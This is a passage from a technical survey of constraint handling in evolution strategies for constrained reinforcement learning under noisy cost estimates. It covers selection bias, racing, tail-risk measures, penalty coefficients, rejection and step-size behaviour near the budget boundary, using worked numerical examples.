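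*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search heuristics can do much better if they never re-evaluate the current solution. If the recorded score is too high, a solution that truly has this score is usually nearby, and the search can still find it. But re-evaluation can make a good solution look bad, so the search replaces it with a worse one.

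The proof concerns an unconstrained benchmark of bit strings, and its reasoning is harder to apply near a budget. In the example, C may be recorded with a return of 140 and a cost of 18.6. None of the five policies, nor any mixture of them, achieves both, so nothing nearby would correct the mistake. B would never replace C, because B's return is only 120.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to run more episodes for every candidate. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* notes that too many episodes make learning slow, while too few may lead the search to select the wrong candidates. Heavy sampling can also hurt exploration. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, a version of MAP-Elites that sampled every solution repeatedly before admitting it did no better than the plain version on two robot tasks, and did worse in one setting. The paper attributes this to the loss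 of promising but unreliable solutions as potential parents, and suggests admitting such solutions first and reassessing them later.

One argument for re-evaluating only the elites is that it takes fewer episodes. Running four more episodes for each of ten elites adds 40 episodes per generation, compared with 400 for doubling the episodes of 100 candidates from four to eight each. When the search re-estimates an elite's cost, it should leave out the episodes that got the elite selected.

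The extra episodes can also be used to evaluate a larger population. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that a larger population can make an evolutionary algorithm far more robust to noise, again for unconstrained problems on bit strings. An evolution strategy gets some of this benefit when it averages its best candidates to form the new centre. But averaging doesn't remove selection bias. If every candidate in the average passed because of a low cost estimate, the average of their estimates is also too low.

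Shared random seeds reduce the noise in comparisons between candidates without extra episodes. The search runs all candidates on the same starting positions and layouts, so none gets an easier set. Tetteh and Fleming do this when they test trained policies, giving episode i the same seed for every policy. If the costs of two policies have correlation ρ across shared episodes, the standard error of the difference between their mean costs is s√(2(1 − ρ)/n). In the example, C's measured mean cost is lower than B's 34% of the time with independent episodes, but 17% with shared episodes and ρ = 0.8.

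Shared seeds don't help with the comparison to a fixed budget, because each estimate still has a standard error of 10. Sharing seeds also correlates the errors across candidates, so an easy set of layouts can make many over-budget candidates appear to be within budget at once. If the seeds never change, the search may find policies that are safe only on those layouts.

Racing gives more episodes to the candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel added racing to CMA-ES in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* and report faster and more robust learning. Their method tracks a confidence interval for each policy and stops once the ranking is good enough. A race that compared candidates' costs with the budget would settle D and E quickly and leave more episodes for A and C. It would also need a cap on episodes, because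 B could take thousands.

The number of episodes needed to estimate mean cost depends heavily on the choice of confidence interval. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible costs. If episode costs can range from 0 to 1,000, an interval of ±5 at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 episodes. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the measured variance, and needs about 3,100 episodes if the sample standard deviation is 20. The normal approximation needs only 62, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage when costs are skewed.

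Finally, the search can demand a margin. It accepts a policy only if the estimated cost plus 1.645 standard errors is at most d. With four episodes and s = 20, the estimate has to be below 8.55. The chances of acceptance are:

| Policy | No margin, n = 4 | Margin, n = 4 | No margin, n = 100 | Margin, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 98% | 64% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| A | 69% | 13% | 99% | 80% |
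| B | 54% | 6% | 69% | 13% |
| C | 31% | 1.6% | 0.6% | <0.01% |
| D | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

At n = 4, the margin excludes C almost every time, but it also excludes B 94% of the time and A 87%. This usually leaves only E, so the search gets a lower return. With 100 episodes, it can normally keep A, whose return is 40 higher than E's.

These figures assume s is known. If the search estimates it from the same four episodes, the multiplier for normally distributed costs rises from 1.645 to 2.353. A margin also has to allow for repeated tests. If C gets ten attempts and needs to pass only once, its chance of acceptance rises from 1.6% to 15%.

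### When the mean is right but the tail is not

With any of these remedies, the search still estimates the mean cost. Even with a perfect estimate, it would accept Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, which has a mean cost of 10 but costs 100 in about one episode in ten. Their tail measure is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is 100 for this policy. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget.

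In their tests of trained policies, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was up to 10.2 times the mean cost. For costs that can't be negative, the largest possible ratio is 10, so the excess must come from rounding. The policy with that ratio, trained on the PointPush1 task, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, so virtually all its cost came from a tenth of its episodes. A four-episode test would miss all of those episodes about two times out of three.

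Tetteh and Fleming also examined when a learner can bring the tail within budget and still earn a high return. On PointGoal1, they compared 17 trained policies, one of them unconstrained for reference. The rest used four kinds of constraint, including a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes and a model that predicts the distribution of future costs. As the penalty on cost increased, return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

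The results on simulated running tasks were much better. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the highest quarter of the costs it predicts and explores optimistically. All three of its training runs were tail-safe on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, as were four of five on Walker2d. A version that penalised only the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the only two tasks where they tried it. None of the methods they compared was tail-safe on four navigation tasks.

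Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, every evaluated OQ-SAC episode was within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

This remains a correlation, since all the controllable tasks were running tasks and all the rest were navigation tasks. To vary the difficulty within one task, they changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth average rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth average reached 397. Each setting had only one training run, and no run was tail-safe, so the experiment can't show where control becomes possible. Most of the main results again rest on only three runs.

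Gao and colleagues' method, extreme value policy optimization (EVO), builds the tail into the constraint. It uses the mean cost as a threshold, collects the samples above it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts x by which they exceed it:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameters ξ and σ set the shape and scale of the tail. EVO then takes a chosen quantile q of this distribution and requires the mean plus q to be at most d. Unlike the margin of 1.645 standard errors, q doesn't shrink to zero as the number of episodes grows, because it reflects how much costs vary between episodes.

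The experiments used a budget of 25, six random seeds and ten million steps per run. EVO's average cost quickly fell below the budget on the navigation tasks and stayed there, with returns similar to those of CPO. The fits used 20 samples, though ten were enough on one task. On PointGoal1, the constraint held consistently with more than 20. EVO also reweights data from earlier policies to get enough extreme samples.

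Gao and colleagues describe the result as zero constraint violation, but their theorem and learning curves concern average cost. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming, who found no tail-safe policy on PointGoal1 and did not test EVO. The theory behind the Pareto fit applies above a high threshold, and the mean is often too low. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones.

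An evolution strategy needs no gradient, so it could easily use a quantile or the average of the worst tenth of episodes as its cost score, but these are harder to estimate than the mean. Under the standard variance formula for quantiles, which Gao and colleagues cite, estimating the 90% quantile of a normally distributed cost takes about 2.9 times as many episodes as estimating the mean with the same standard error. The worst-tenth average is also hard to estimate from a small sample, since a tenth of four episodes is less than one episode.

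### Comparisons of constraint-handling techniques

Studies that compare several techniques under noisy constraints are rare, and most of the available comparisons answer a slightly different question. Halim and colleagues come closest. They compare their algorithm, CR-EA-C, with four others on problems where both the objective and the constraints are random, and where all constraints must hold together with a set probability. The algorithms handle feasibility in very different ways:

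- ASIA, an immune algorithm, ranks feasible solutions above infeasible ones, using a lower confidence bound on the probability of feasibility.
- IOM, its predecessor, gives more samples to solutions that look feasible.
- SSGA, a genetic algorithm, multiplies a feasibility score by an optimality score and gradually shifts the weight from optimality to feasibility.
- HPSO, a particle swarm method, trains a neural network to predict objective values and feasibility.

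CR-EA-C sorts solutions into feasible, infeasible and undecided, and takes extra samples of promising undecided ones. Its ranking belongs with the feasibility rules. Halim and colleagues report that it consistently met the required probability with competitive objective values. But the five algorithms also differ in how they create and sample candidates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of constraint handling.

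The method would also need many episodes to train neural networks. It sets the population size N at ten times the number of parameters and the sampling budget per generation at 2N·S, where S is the number of samples that would confirm feasibility if none of them broke a constraint. For a permitted violation probability of 10%, S is 51, so a policy with 10,000 weights would have a budget of about 10 million episodes per generation.

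*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) is a cleaner comparison, but without noise. They put four techniques into the same differential evolution algorithm and ran each 30 times on 14 test functions whose objectives or constraints change over time. No technique was best overall. Feasibility rules and the ε-constrained method, which ignores violations up to a tolerance ε, had the lowest average error, stochastic ranking was fastest, and the penalty method most often reached the optimum.

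These results may not carry over to noisy costs. The algorithm re-evaluates two solutions in each generation. If either value differs from its earlier one, the algorithm treats the problem as changed and re-evaluates the whole population. With random episode costs, it would do this in almost every generation.

Other comparisons are less relevant here. He, Fan and colleagues found stochastic ranking and the ε-constrained method the most effective of six techniques on a pressure vessel design problem without noise. *Chance-Constrained Bi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization for the Open-Pit Mining Operational Planning Problem* (2026) compares four evolutionary algorithms under uncertainty but converts the chance constraints into deterministic conditions, so selection doesn't depend on random samples of the constraints.

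*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) lists the need for noiseless constraints as a limitation of augmented Lagrangians, but its experiment doesn't test this. The augmented Lagrangian lost to two other Bayesian methods on a synthetic problem, even though it alone had access to the true objective function.

None of these comparisons uses a constrained Markov decision process, but *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. Its policy assigns transport tasks to vehicles and must keep the average delay within a limit. Hu, Wang and colleagues train the policy with an evolution strategy and a form of stochastic ranking. Their method outperformed five other algorithms on eight training and eight unseen instances, and performed robustly on 40 more with added noise.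 These results show that the combination can work, but not whether feasibility rules or a penalty would have done as well in the same evolution strategy.

A direct comparison would use the same evolution strategy and the same total number of episodes for every technique, including any episodes used for re-evaluation. It would also have to test the final policies on fresh episodes, because the estimates from the search would favour whichever technique had selected the luckiest candidates.

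## Penalty functions

Penalty functions combine return and cost into a single score, so an evolution strategy can rank candidates as if the problem had no constraint. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces the idea to Courant's work in the 1940s and calls it the most common approach in the field. Most evolutionary algorithms use exterior penalties, which allow the search to start with candidates that exceed the budget. Interior penalties grow as a candidate's cost approaches the budget from below, so the search must start with a feasible candidate.

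### Linear, hinge and squared penalties

Three scores are easy to confuse. All use a coefficient λ that the user sets:

- linear penalty: J − λ(J_C − d)
- hinge penalty: J − λ·max(0, J_C − d)
- squared hinge: J − λ·max(0, J_C − d)²

The linear penalty is the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier λ. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes it as a Lagrangian solver whose step size for λ is zero. Unlike the other two, it also adds a bonus for unused budget. At λ = 4, policy E gains 80 points for being 20 units under budget, which lifts it from last place to first. Because of this bonus, the linear penalty never selects B, as the earlier table of Lagrangian scores showed.

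Ramirez and colleagues prove the same failure in a problem with one variable, which is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but cos x + c·sin x is lowest at an end of the interval, whatever the coefficient c. They exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism, and such a penalty works in their example when ε = 0.6, because cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.6) is lowest at the solution for every c above 2.

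The hinge penalty leaves E, A and B with their returns of 60, 100 and 120. C scores 140 − 5λ and D scores 180 − 35λ. C drops below B when λ exceeds 4, and D drops below B when λ exceeds about 1.7, so B ranks first for every λ above 4. With the squared hinge, C scores 140 − 25λ and D scores 180 − 1,225λ, and B ranks first for every λ above 0.8.

### When a finite coefficient is enough

The squared hinge works here only because none of the five policies is barely over budget. Mixtures of C and E can be. A mixture that exceeds the budget by v, up to 5 units, has a return of 124 + 3.2v. Under the hinge penalty it scores 124 + (3.2 − λ)v, so v = 0 is best for any λ above 3.2. Under the squared hinge it scores 124 + 3.2v − λv², which is highest at v = 1.6/λ. The best mixture is therefore 1.6 units over budget at λ = 1 and 0.1 over at λ = 16. No finite λ brings the excess to zero, because the squared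 penalty is nearly flat near v = 0 while the return still rises by 3.2 per unit.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the hinge penalty is exact for constrained policy updates, meaning that it has the same optimal solutions as the constrained problem, if λ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. In the example, λ has to be strictly larger because C ties with the optimal mixture at 3.2. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule for constrained Markov decision processes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to be exact, and that only certain penalties with a kink, under further conditions, are exact at a finite one.

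If there is no duality gap, no policy's Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ* exceeds J*, so a policy that is v over budget has a return of at most J* + λ*v. The hinge penalty subtracts λv from that return, so the policy's score is at most J* − (λ − λ*)v, which is below J* once λ exceeds λ*.

If the search can only output single policies, the gap raises this threshold. A policy that is v over budget might have a return as high as J* + gap + λ*v, so λ may have to exceed λ* + gap/v. For C, this gives 3.2 + 4/5 = 4, as above. If the list also included a policy on the line between E and C that was only 0.1 over budget, the threshold would be 43.2. An evolution strategy over deterministic networks could encounter many such policies.

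Very large penalty coefficients can cause problems for gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the approximation error of their update grows in proportion to the coefficient λ, and *CSPO* warns of noisier gradients. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the hinge with a smooth curve that is never completely flat, so the penalty influences the policy before it reaches the limit, possibly at some loss of reward. A strategy that only ranks candidates doesn't use gradients, so gradient noise and the hinge's kink don't harm it.

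A large λ still affects which candidates shape the next generation. Coello Coello describes the minimum penalty rule, which keeps the penalty just above the level at which over-budget solutions would win. At λ = 5, B scores 120, C 115 and A 100. A strategy that averages the best two therefore uses B and C and approaches the budget from both sides. Above λ = 8 it uses B and A, and above 16 E also outranks C, which is the order feasibility rules impose directly. According to Coello Coello, too high a penalty can also trap the search in one feasible region when a better one lies beyond an infeasible one.

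### The hinge under noise

Errors in the cost estimate cancel on average in a linear penalty, but not in a hinge penalty. If B's estimate is 10 too low, its penalty stays at zero. If the estimate is 10 too high, B's estimated cost is 34 and its penalty rises to 9λ. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

For a normally distributed estimate with standard error e, the average estimated violation is

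(J_C − d)·Φ(z) + e·φ(z), with z = (J_C − d)/e,

where φ is the standard normal density. With four episodes per policy and e = 10, the three policies that matter most come out as follows:

- A: −5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352 = 1.98
- B: −1 × 0.460 + 10 × 0.397 = 3.51
- C: 5 × 0.691 + 10 × 0.352 = 6.98

The last three columns show the average score, which is the return minus λ times the average estimated violation.

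| Policy | True violation | Average estimated violation | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.08 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| A | 0 | 1.98 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| B | 0 | 3.51 | 102.5 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| C | 5 | 6.98 | 105.1 | 70.2 | 35.3 |
| D | 35 | 35.00 | 5.0 | −170.0 | −345.0 |

B has a higher average score than C when (6.98 − 3.51)λ exceeds 20, which requires λ > 5.8. It also scores higher than A when (3.51 − 1.98)λ is below 20, which requires λ < 13.1. Just below this range C scores highest, and just above it A does, until E overtakes A at about λ = 21. Without noise, any λ above 4 was good enough. With noise, λ can also be too large, because the bias is greatest for policies near the budget. A policy exactly on budget receives an average penalty of 0.4λe, although it should receive none.

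More episodes widen the range of λ for which B wins. With 100 episodes per policy, the standard error is 2 and the range is about 4.3 to 51. With the squared hinge and four episodes, the range is about 0.33 to 0.93.

Despite B's high average score, C has the top score more often at λ = 10, in 43% of generations against 39% for B. Even at λ = 13, the two have the top score about equally often. C scores its full 140 whenever it looks feasible. When it looks infeasible, it often scores far lower, which pulls down its average, but the size of the shortfall doesn't affect a ranking. The range from 5.8 to 13.1 therefore applies to searches that average scores over many evaluations. A strategy that ranks fresh estimates in each generation will favour C more often than the averages suggest.

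Applying the hinge to each episode and then averaging, as *Multi-fidelity Constrained Optimization for Stochastic Black Box Simulators* (2023) does, doesn't solve the problem. This gives an unbiased estimate of how far single episodes exceed the budget, which is closer to a per-episode constraint than to a limit on the mean. In the example, where single episodes have a standard deviation of 20, B would win for λ between about 6.2 and 10.3, however many episodes the search ran.

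*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains a related difficulty with gradient methods. They need separate estimates of the constraint's value and its gradient, and the mismatch between these estimates causes bias. Earlier work dealt with this by assuming exact constraints, running extra evaluations or smoothing the estimates over time.

### Static, dynamic and adaptive coefficients

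A static penalty keeps its coefficients fixed for the whole search, though they may depend on the size of the violation. In Homaifar's version, which Coello Coello describes, the user divides violations into levels and gives higher levels larger coefficients. This requires 2l + 1 parameters per constraint for l levels, or five for a single budget with two levels. Other static penalties depend only on how many constraints a candidate breaks. With one budget, such a penalty is the same for C and D, although D exceeds the budget by seven times as much.

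A dynamic penalty changes with the generation number t and usually grows. Joines and Houck's formula multiplies the violation, or its square, by (0.5t)^α, where α is 1 or 2. The low early coefficient lets the search explore over-budget policies, and the later growth is meant to bring it back within budget. Without noise, a growing coefficient suits both the hinge, whose λ only has to pass a threshold, and the squared hinge, whose λ must keep increasing.

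With noise, the schedule can raise λ too far. If the five policies stayed the same and α = 1, the hinge coefficient would on average favour B from generation 12 to generation 26, then A, and then E from generation 43 onwards. With α = 2, it would favour B from generation 5 to generation 7. A schedule that keeps raising λ therefore also has to raise the number of episodes, or stop at some maximum λ.

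An adaptive penalty sets its coefficient according to the progress of the search. *The Oracle Penalty Method* gives a well-known rule that divides λ by β₁ if the best candidate has been feasible in each of the last k generations, multiplies λ by β₂ if it has been infeasible in all of them, and otherwise leaves λ unchanged. With exact costs, λ would fluctuate around 4 in the example, the value the minimum penalty rule would give.

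With four episodes per policy, the rule relies on estimated feasibility, and the winner of a generation tends to be a candidate whose cost estimate is low by luck. The winner looks feasible in 80% of generations at λ = 10 and in 68% at λ = 5. The share falls to half only at about λ = 2.6. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, λ drifts down towards that value, where C wins more than half the generations. Re-evaluating the winner before applying the rule would remove this selection bias, as it does for the Lagrangian update. Rahimi and colleagues also note that users find it hard to set the number of generations between changes to λ.

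### Sweeps of fixed coefficients

In an early sweep for evolutionary reinforcement learning with constraints, Hu and colleagues tested eight penalty coefficients from 0.00001 to 100 on five robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with a limit of 0.4 on average torque. No single coefficient suited all tasks. Coefficients of 0.00001 and 0.0001 gave rewards of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, while 0.1 did well on Swimmer. Coefficients up to 0.1 often gave high reward but also high violation, and those of 1 or more usually gave lower violation but poor reward.

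This 2023 sweep gives little evidence about penalties in selection, however, because its linear penalty applied only to a gradient-based learner, which trained alongside the population and on its experience. Evolution selected the population by reward alone. With large penalty coefficients on HalfCheetah, constraint violation fell early in training and then rose again along with reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the learner's penalty and reward-only selection.

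Later sweeps without an evolving population also found that the best coefficient depends on the task. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested 25 fixed values from 0.1 to 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten training runs for each, and picked the best value for each cost limit. With a limit of 25, their choice went over budget on PointPush1, with an average cost of 28, but left most of the budget unused on PointCircle1, where the average cost was 4.8.

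In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) applied fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 after training to make actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The largest multiplier up to which the policy kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return was 1 in a grid world, 10 on two robot tasks and 30 on two others. They had already rescaled costs by their standard deviation in each environment, so different cost units don't explain this thirtyfold range. On two navigation tasks, a larger multiplier sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget, possibly in part because the multiplier acts only on the predicted cost of the next step.

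Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that one fixed hinge coefficient gave good results across tasks when they standardised their estimates of how much each action adds to reward and cost. An evolution strategy could standardise returns and costs within each generation, but the same coefficient would then set a different trade-off between raw return and cost as the population changed. None of these studies varied a hinge coefficient within evolutionary selection, so how sensitive the results are to its value there remains largely untested.

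### Guarantees and the knowledge they require

Of the four guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes, a penalty can offer only a feasible limit. With exact costs and no duality gap, every policy with the highest hinge score is feasible and optimal if λ exceeds λ*. An upper bound on λ* is enough to choose λ, and the user can calculate one from a safe policy and a ceiling on returns. If E is known to return 60 at a cost of 5, and no policy can return more than 180, then λ* is at most (180 − 60)/(25 − 5) = 6. With a duality gap, the user also needs to know the gap and the smallest violation of any over-budget policy, which is rarely possible. In both cases the search must find a policy with the highest score, and an evolution strategy may stop at a local optimum that is over budget.

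A linear penalty with λ above λ* also selects a feasible policy, since the slope of g(λ) is never negative there, but that policy's return can be far below the best, as with E in the example. If the trade-off between return and cost is linear, the squared hinge leaves a violation of about λ*/(2λ), so a user who knows λ* could lower the budget by that amount in advance.

Noise weakens even this guarantee. A suitable λ then has both a lower and an upper limit, which depend on the returns and costs that the search is still estimating.

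A fixed penalty coefficient can't guarantee an average cost within budget because, unlike a multiplier, it doesn't respond to accumulated excess. The adaptive rule counts feasible winners but ignores how far the others exceeded the budget. Exterior penalties also rule out safe learning, since the search has to run over-budget policies to penalise them. A good penalised score doesn't guarantee anything about new episodes. An infinite penalty, which rejects every candidate that looks infeasible, removes the choice of λ, but it still ignores the size of the excess, requires running over-budget policies, and guarantees nothing about new episodes.

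## Rejecting infeasible policies outright

The death penalty needs no coefficient. It gives every candidate that looks infeasible the worst possible score:

score = Ĵ if Ĉ ≤ d, and −∞ otherwise,

where Ĵ and Ĉ are the candidate's average return and average cost over its episodes. Another name for this rule is the extreme barrier. In a common variant, resampling, the search throws away any candidate that looks infeasible and draws another, until it has a full batch of apparently feasible ones.

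With exact costs, the death penalty picks B from the five policies. It would still pick B if another policy were only 0.1 over budget, whereas the hinge penalty needed a coefficient above 43 to do so in that case.

With four episodes per policy, this rule picks B in only 37% of generations and C, which is over budget, in 31%, as the earlier table of noisy estimates showed. The hinge penalty with λ = 10 picked C more often, in 43% of generations. Reducing C's share below 31% requires better estimates, because the hinge penalty is zero for any candidate that looks feasible, whatever the coefficient.

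### Starting over budget

If every candidate is over budget, they all score −∞ and their order is arbitrary, so the centre of the evolution strategy moves at random. The problem is milder when only some candidates look feasible. If the strategy averages the best 50 of 100 and only 31 look feasible, it fills the other 19 places arbitrarily from the rest.

With exact costs, C and D both score −∞, but noise in the cost estimates provides a faint signal. When costs are estimated from four episodes, C looks feasible 31% of the time and D 0.02%, so policies like C survive far more often. With resampling, this difference affects how many episodes the search needs. If all candidates have about the same safety cost as C, the search has to run 324 of them to fill 100 places. If they have about the same safety cost as D, it has to run about 4,300 candidates, or 17,000 episodes, to fill a single place,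 and the candidate that fills it is still over budget.

Rejection requires a feasible starting policy. Some tasks have an obvious one, such as hardly moving when the constraint is a robot's speed limit. Without one, the search has to rank over-budget candidates instead of rejecting them, for example by how far they exceed the budget, as feasibility rules do.

### Steps that shrink at the boundary

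A search that starts within budget and climbs towards higher return often ends up close to the limit, where rejection can disrupt the step-size rule. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, studied the simplest case, in which the objective rises steadily in one direction and a flat boundary separates feasible from infeasible points. In each generation, the strategy draws N feasible candidates by resampling and moves its centre to the best one. The objective has no maximum, so a working strategy should keep moving along the boundary with ever larger steps.

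The difficulty depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the objective rises fastest and the direction that crosses the boundary most directly. For a policy, a small angle means that changes that raise return also raise cost, as is probably the case in a running task with a speed limit.

Chotard and colleagues prove that if the step size σ is fixed, the strategy moves along the boundary at a constant average speed. This speed can be very low. In their simulations, progress per candidate was roughly proportional to θ² for small angles θ, so halving the angle made the search about four times slower.

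If the strategy adapts σ, it may stop altogether. Chotard and colleagues prove this for a slightly modified version of the CMA-ES step-size rule that uses only the latest move. The logarithm of σ then changes at an average rate per generation of

(E‖z‖² − 2)/(2Dn),

where n is the number of parameters and D is a damping constant. The vector z is the selected step divided by σ, counting only the two dimensions that contain the angle θ. A purely random step has an average squared length of 2 in those dimensions, so σ shrinks geometrically whenever selected steps are shorter than random ones.

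Rejection shortens the steps when θ is small. Resampling removes every candidate beyond the boundary, and the best remaining candidates lie just inside it, close to the centre. Moving along the boundary hardly changes the objective, so selection doesn't favour long steps in that direction either. As the step size σ shrinks, the centre gets proportionally closer to the boundary, so the next generation has the same geometry on a smaller scale. If σ falls by 5% per generation, all future steps total only about 20 times the current one.

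In two-dimensional simulations, rules with a memory of earlier moves failed in the same way. Larger populations and longer memories widened the range of angles θ that the strategy could handle. But the required population grew as 1/θ, or the required memory as 1/θ², so no fixed setting worked for every angle. Weaker damping made σ grow at every angle, but also on a problem where the strategy should have converged.

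This failure is slow for large policies. The average squared length can't be negative, so the rate can't be lower than −1/(Dn). With D = 1, σ takes at least seven generations to halve for a policy with ten parameters, and at least 6,900 generations for one with 10,000.

Older step-size rules have a similar problem. The one-fifth rule increases σ if more than a fifth of candidates improve on the current point, and reduces it otherwise. From a point on the boundary, a fraction θ/360° of random directions are both feasible and improving, which is less than a fifth when θ is below 72°. Spettel and Beyer (2018) cite a proof that a strategy that generates one candidate per generation and uses a variant of this rule converges prematurely.

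One known remedy is to use CMA-ES, which can stretch its sampling distribution along the boundary. This has the same effect as a larger angle, and Chotard and colleagues give it as one reason to adapt the covariance matrix in constrained problems. However, adapting a full matrix takes a lot of computation for a large network. The other remedy is projection, which moves an infeasible candidate to the nearest feasible point instead of discarding it. According to Chotard and colleagues, earlier work showed that a strategy with projection can handle every angle with fixed settings.

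The choice between discarding and projecting also comes up for curved boundaries. Spettel, Beyer and Hellwig (2019) list analyses of both on a problem whose feasible region is a cone with the optimum at its tip, so the feasible space narrows as the search approaches the optimum. *Analysis of the (μ/μ_I,λ)-CSA-ES with Repair by Projection* (2019) analyses projection for strategies that average several good candidates. Projection is of little use for a cost budget, however, because nobody can calculate which nearby network weights would bring the expected cost down to 25.

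Chotard and colleagues also assume an exact feasibility test. Suppose instead that cost estimates have a standard error of 10, the budget is 25, and σ has become so small that all candidates have true costs between 24 and 26. Each candidate then looks feasible with a probability between 46% and 54%, so rejection barely distinguishes between them. Selection now depends almost entirely on return, which may stop σ from shrinking further but can also move the centre over the budget.

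### A strategy with a convergence proof

Diouane and colleagues add two safeguards to rejection. Their algorithm tolerates a small excess that shrinks with the step size, and it moves only if the estimated return rises by at least a minimum amount. They minimise a loss f, and the algorithm works as follows for a policy with return J and a cost budget d.

1. Start from a policy x₀ whose estimated cost exceeds d by at most ε_cσ₀, where ε_c is a positive constant.
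2. At iteration k, draw N candidates around the current policy x_k and rank them by their estimates.
3. Combine the best ones into a direction u_k of limited length. The trial policy is x_k + σ_ku_k.
4. Estimate the trial policy's return and cost. If its estimated cost exceeds d by more than ε_cσ_k, its score is −∞.
5. If its score is higher than the recorded return of x_k by at least κσ_k²/2, move to the trial policy and multiply the step size by γ. Otherwise keep x_k and divide the step size by γ.

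The constant κ is positive and γ is slightly above 1. With ε_c = 50, for example, a trial policy passes if its estimated cost is at most 30 when σ = 0.1, but at most 25.5 when σ = 0.01.

The convergence proof assumes that return is bounded above and changes smoothly with the parameters. It follows a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures the progress of the whole algorithm:

Φ_k = −νJ(x_k) + (1 − ν)σ_k²,

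where ν is a weight between 0 and 1. If a trial fails, the policy stays the same and σ_k shrinks, so Φ falls. If it succeeds and the estimates are accurate, return rises by enough to outweigh the growth of σ_k. A lucky estimate can make the algorithm accept a worse policy, but with sufficiently accurate estimates Φ still falls on average by at least a constant times σ_k². Return can't rise forever, so the squared step sizes must have a finite sum, and σ_k tends to zero with probability 1.

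The main theorem describes a limit point x*, a policy that the search approaches along some sequence of iterations. If the strategy's directions along this sequence approach a direction u that doesn't lead out of the feasible region, then, to first order, return doesn't rise along u. "Globally convergent" here means this holds from any permitted starting point. x* may still be far from the best policy, and the theorem gives no speed of convergence.

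Suppose, for contradiction, that return rises along u. Then the gain from a step is proportional to σ_k, while the required gain is proportional to σ_k², so for small σ_k the trial succeeds whenever the estimates are accurate. Since they are accurate more than half the time, σ_k would keep growing back, which contradicts the fact that it tends to zero.

As printed, this proof has a gap. It shows that σ_k tends to grow in iterations whose direction is close to u, then assumes that every late iteration is like this. For example, if a strategy tries one random direction per iteration from a point on a boundary with θ = 36°, only a tenth of directions are both feasible and improving, so σ_k shrinks about nine times for each time it grows. The search may stop there, although better feasible policies are nearby. A larger N makes this less likely, but the algorithm sets no minimum for N. The theorem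 therefore doesn't clearly rule out the premature convergence found in the boundary analyses.

The proof also assumes that x* is feasible. An accepted policy's true cost can exceed the budget by up to 2ε_cσ_k, because the test tolerates an estimated excess of ε_cσ_k and the estimate may be too low by the same amount. This excess vanishes if the search keeps accepting new policies as σ_k shrinks. But the algorithm never retests its current policy against the tighter limit. If that policy is slightly over budget and no later trial beats it, the search converges to an infeasible policy.

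### How accurate the estimates must be

The estimated returns of the current and the trial policy must both be within ε_fσ_k² of the truth with probability p > 1/2, where ε_f is less than κ/4. This sounds lenient, but the theorem also limits their root-mean-square error to ε_vσ_k² for some constant ε_v. Its two further conditions on p and ν combine into

p/√(1 − p) ≥ 16γ²ε_v/κ.

If the errors are normal and independent and γ is close to 1, this holds only when each standard error is below about 0.14κσ_k². The estimates are then accurate about 86% of the time, so a probability just above one half isn't enough in practice.

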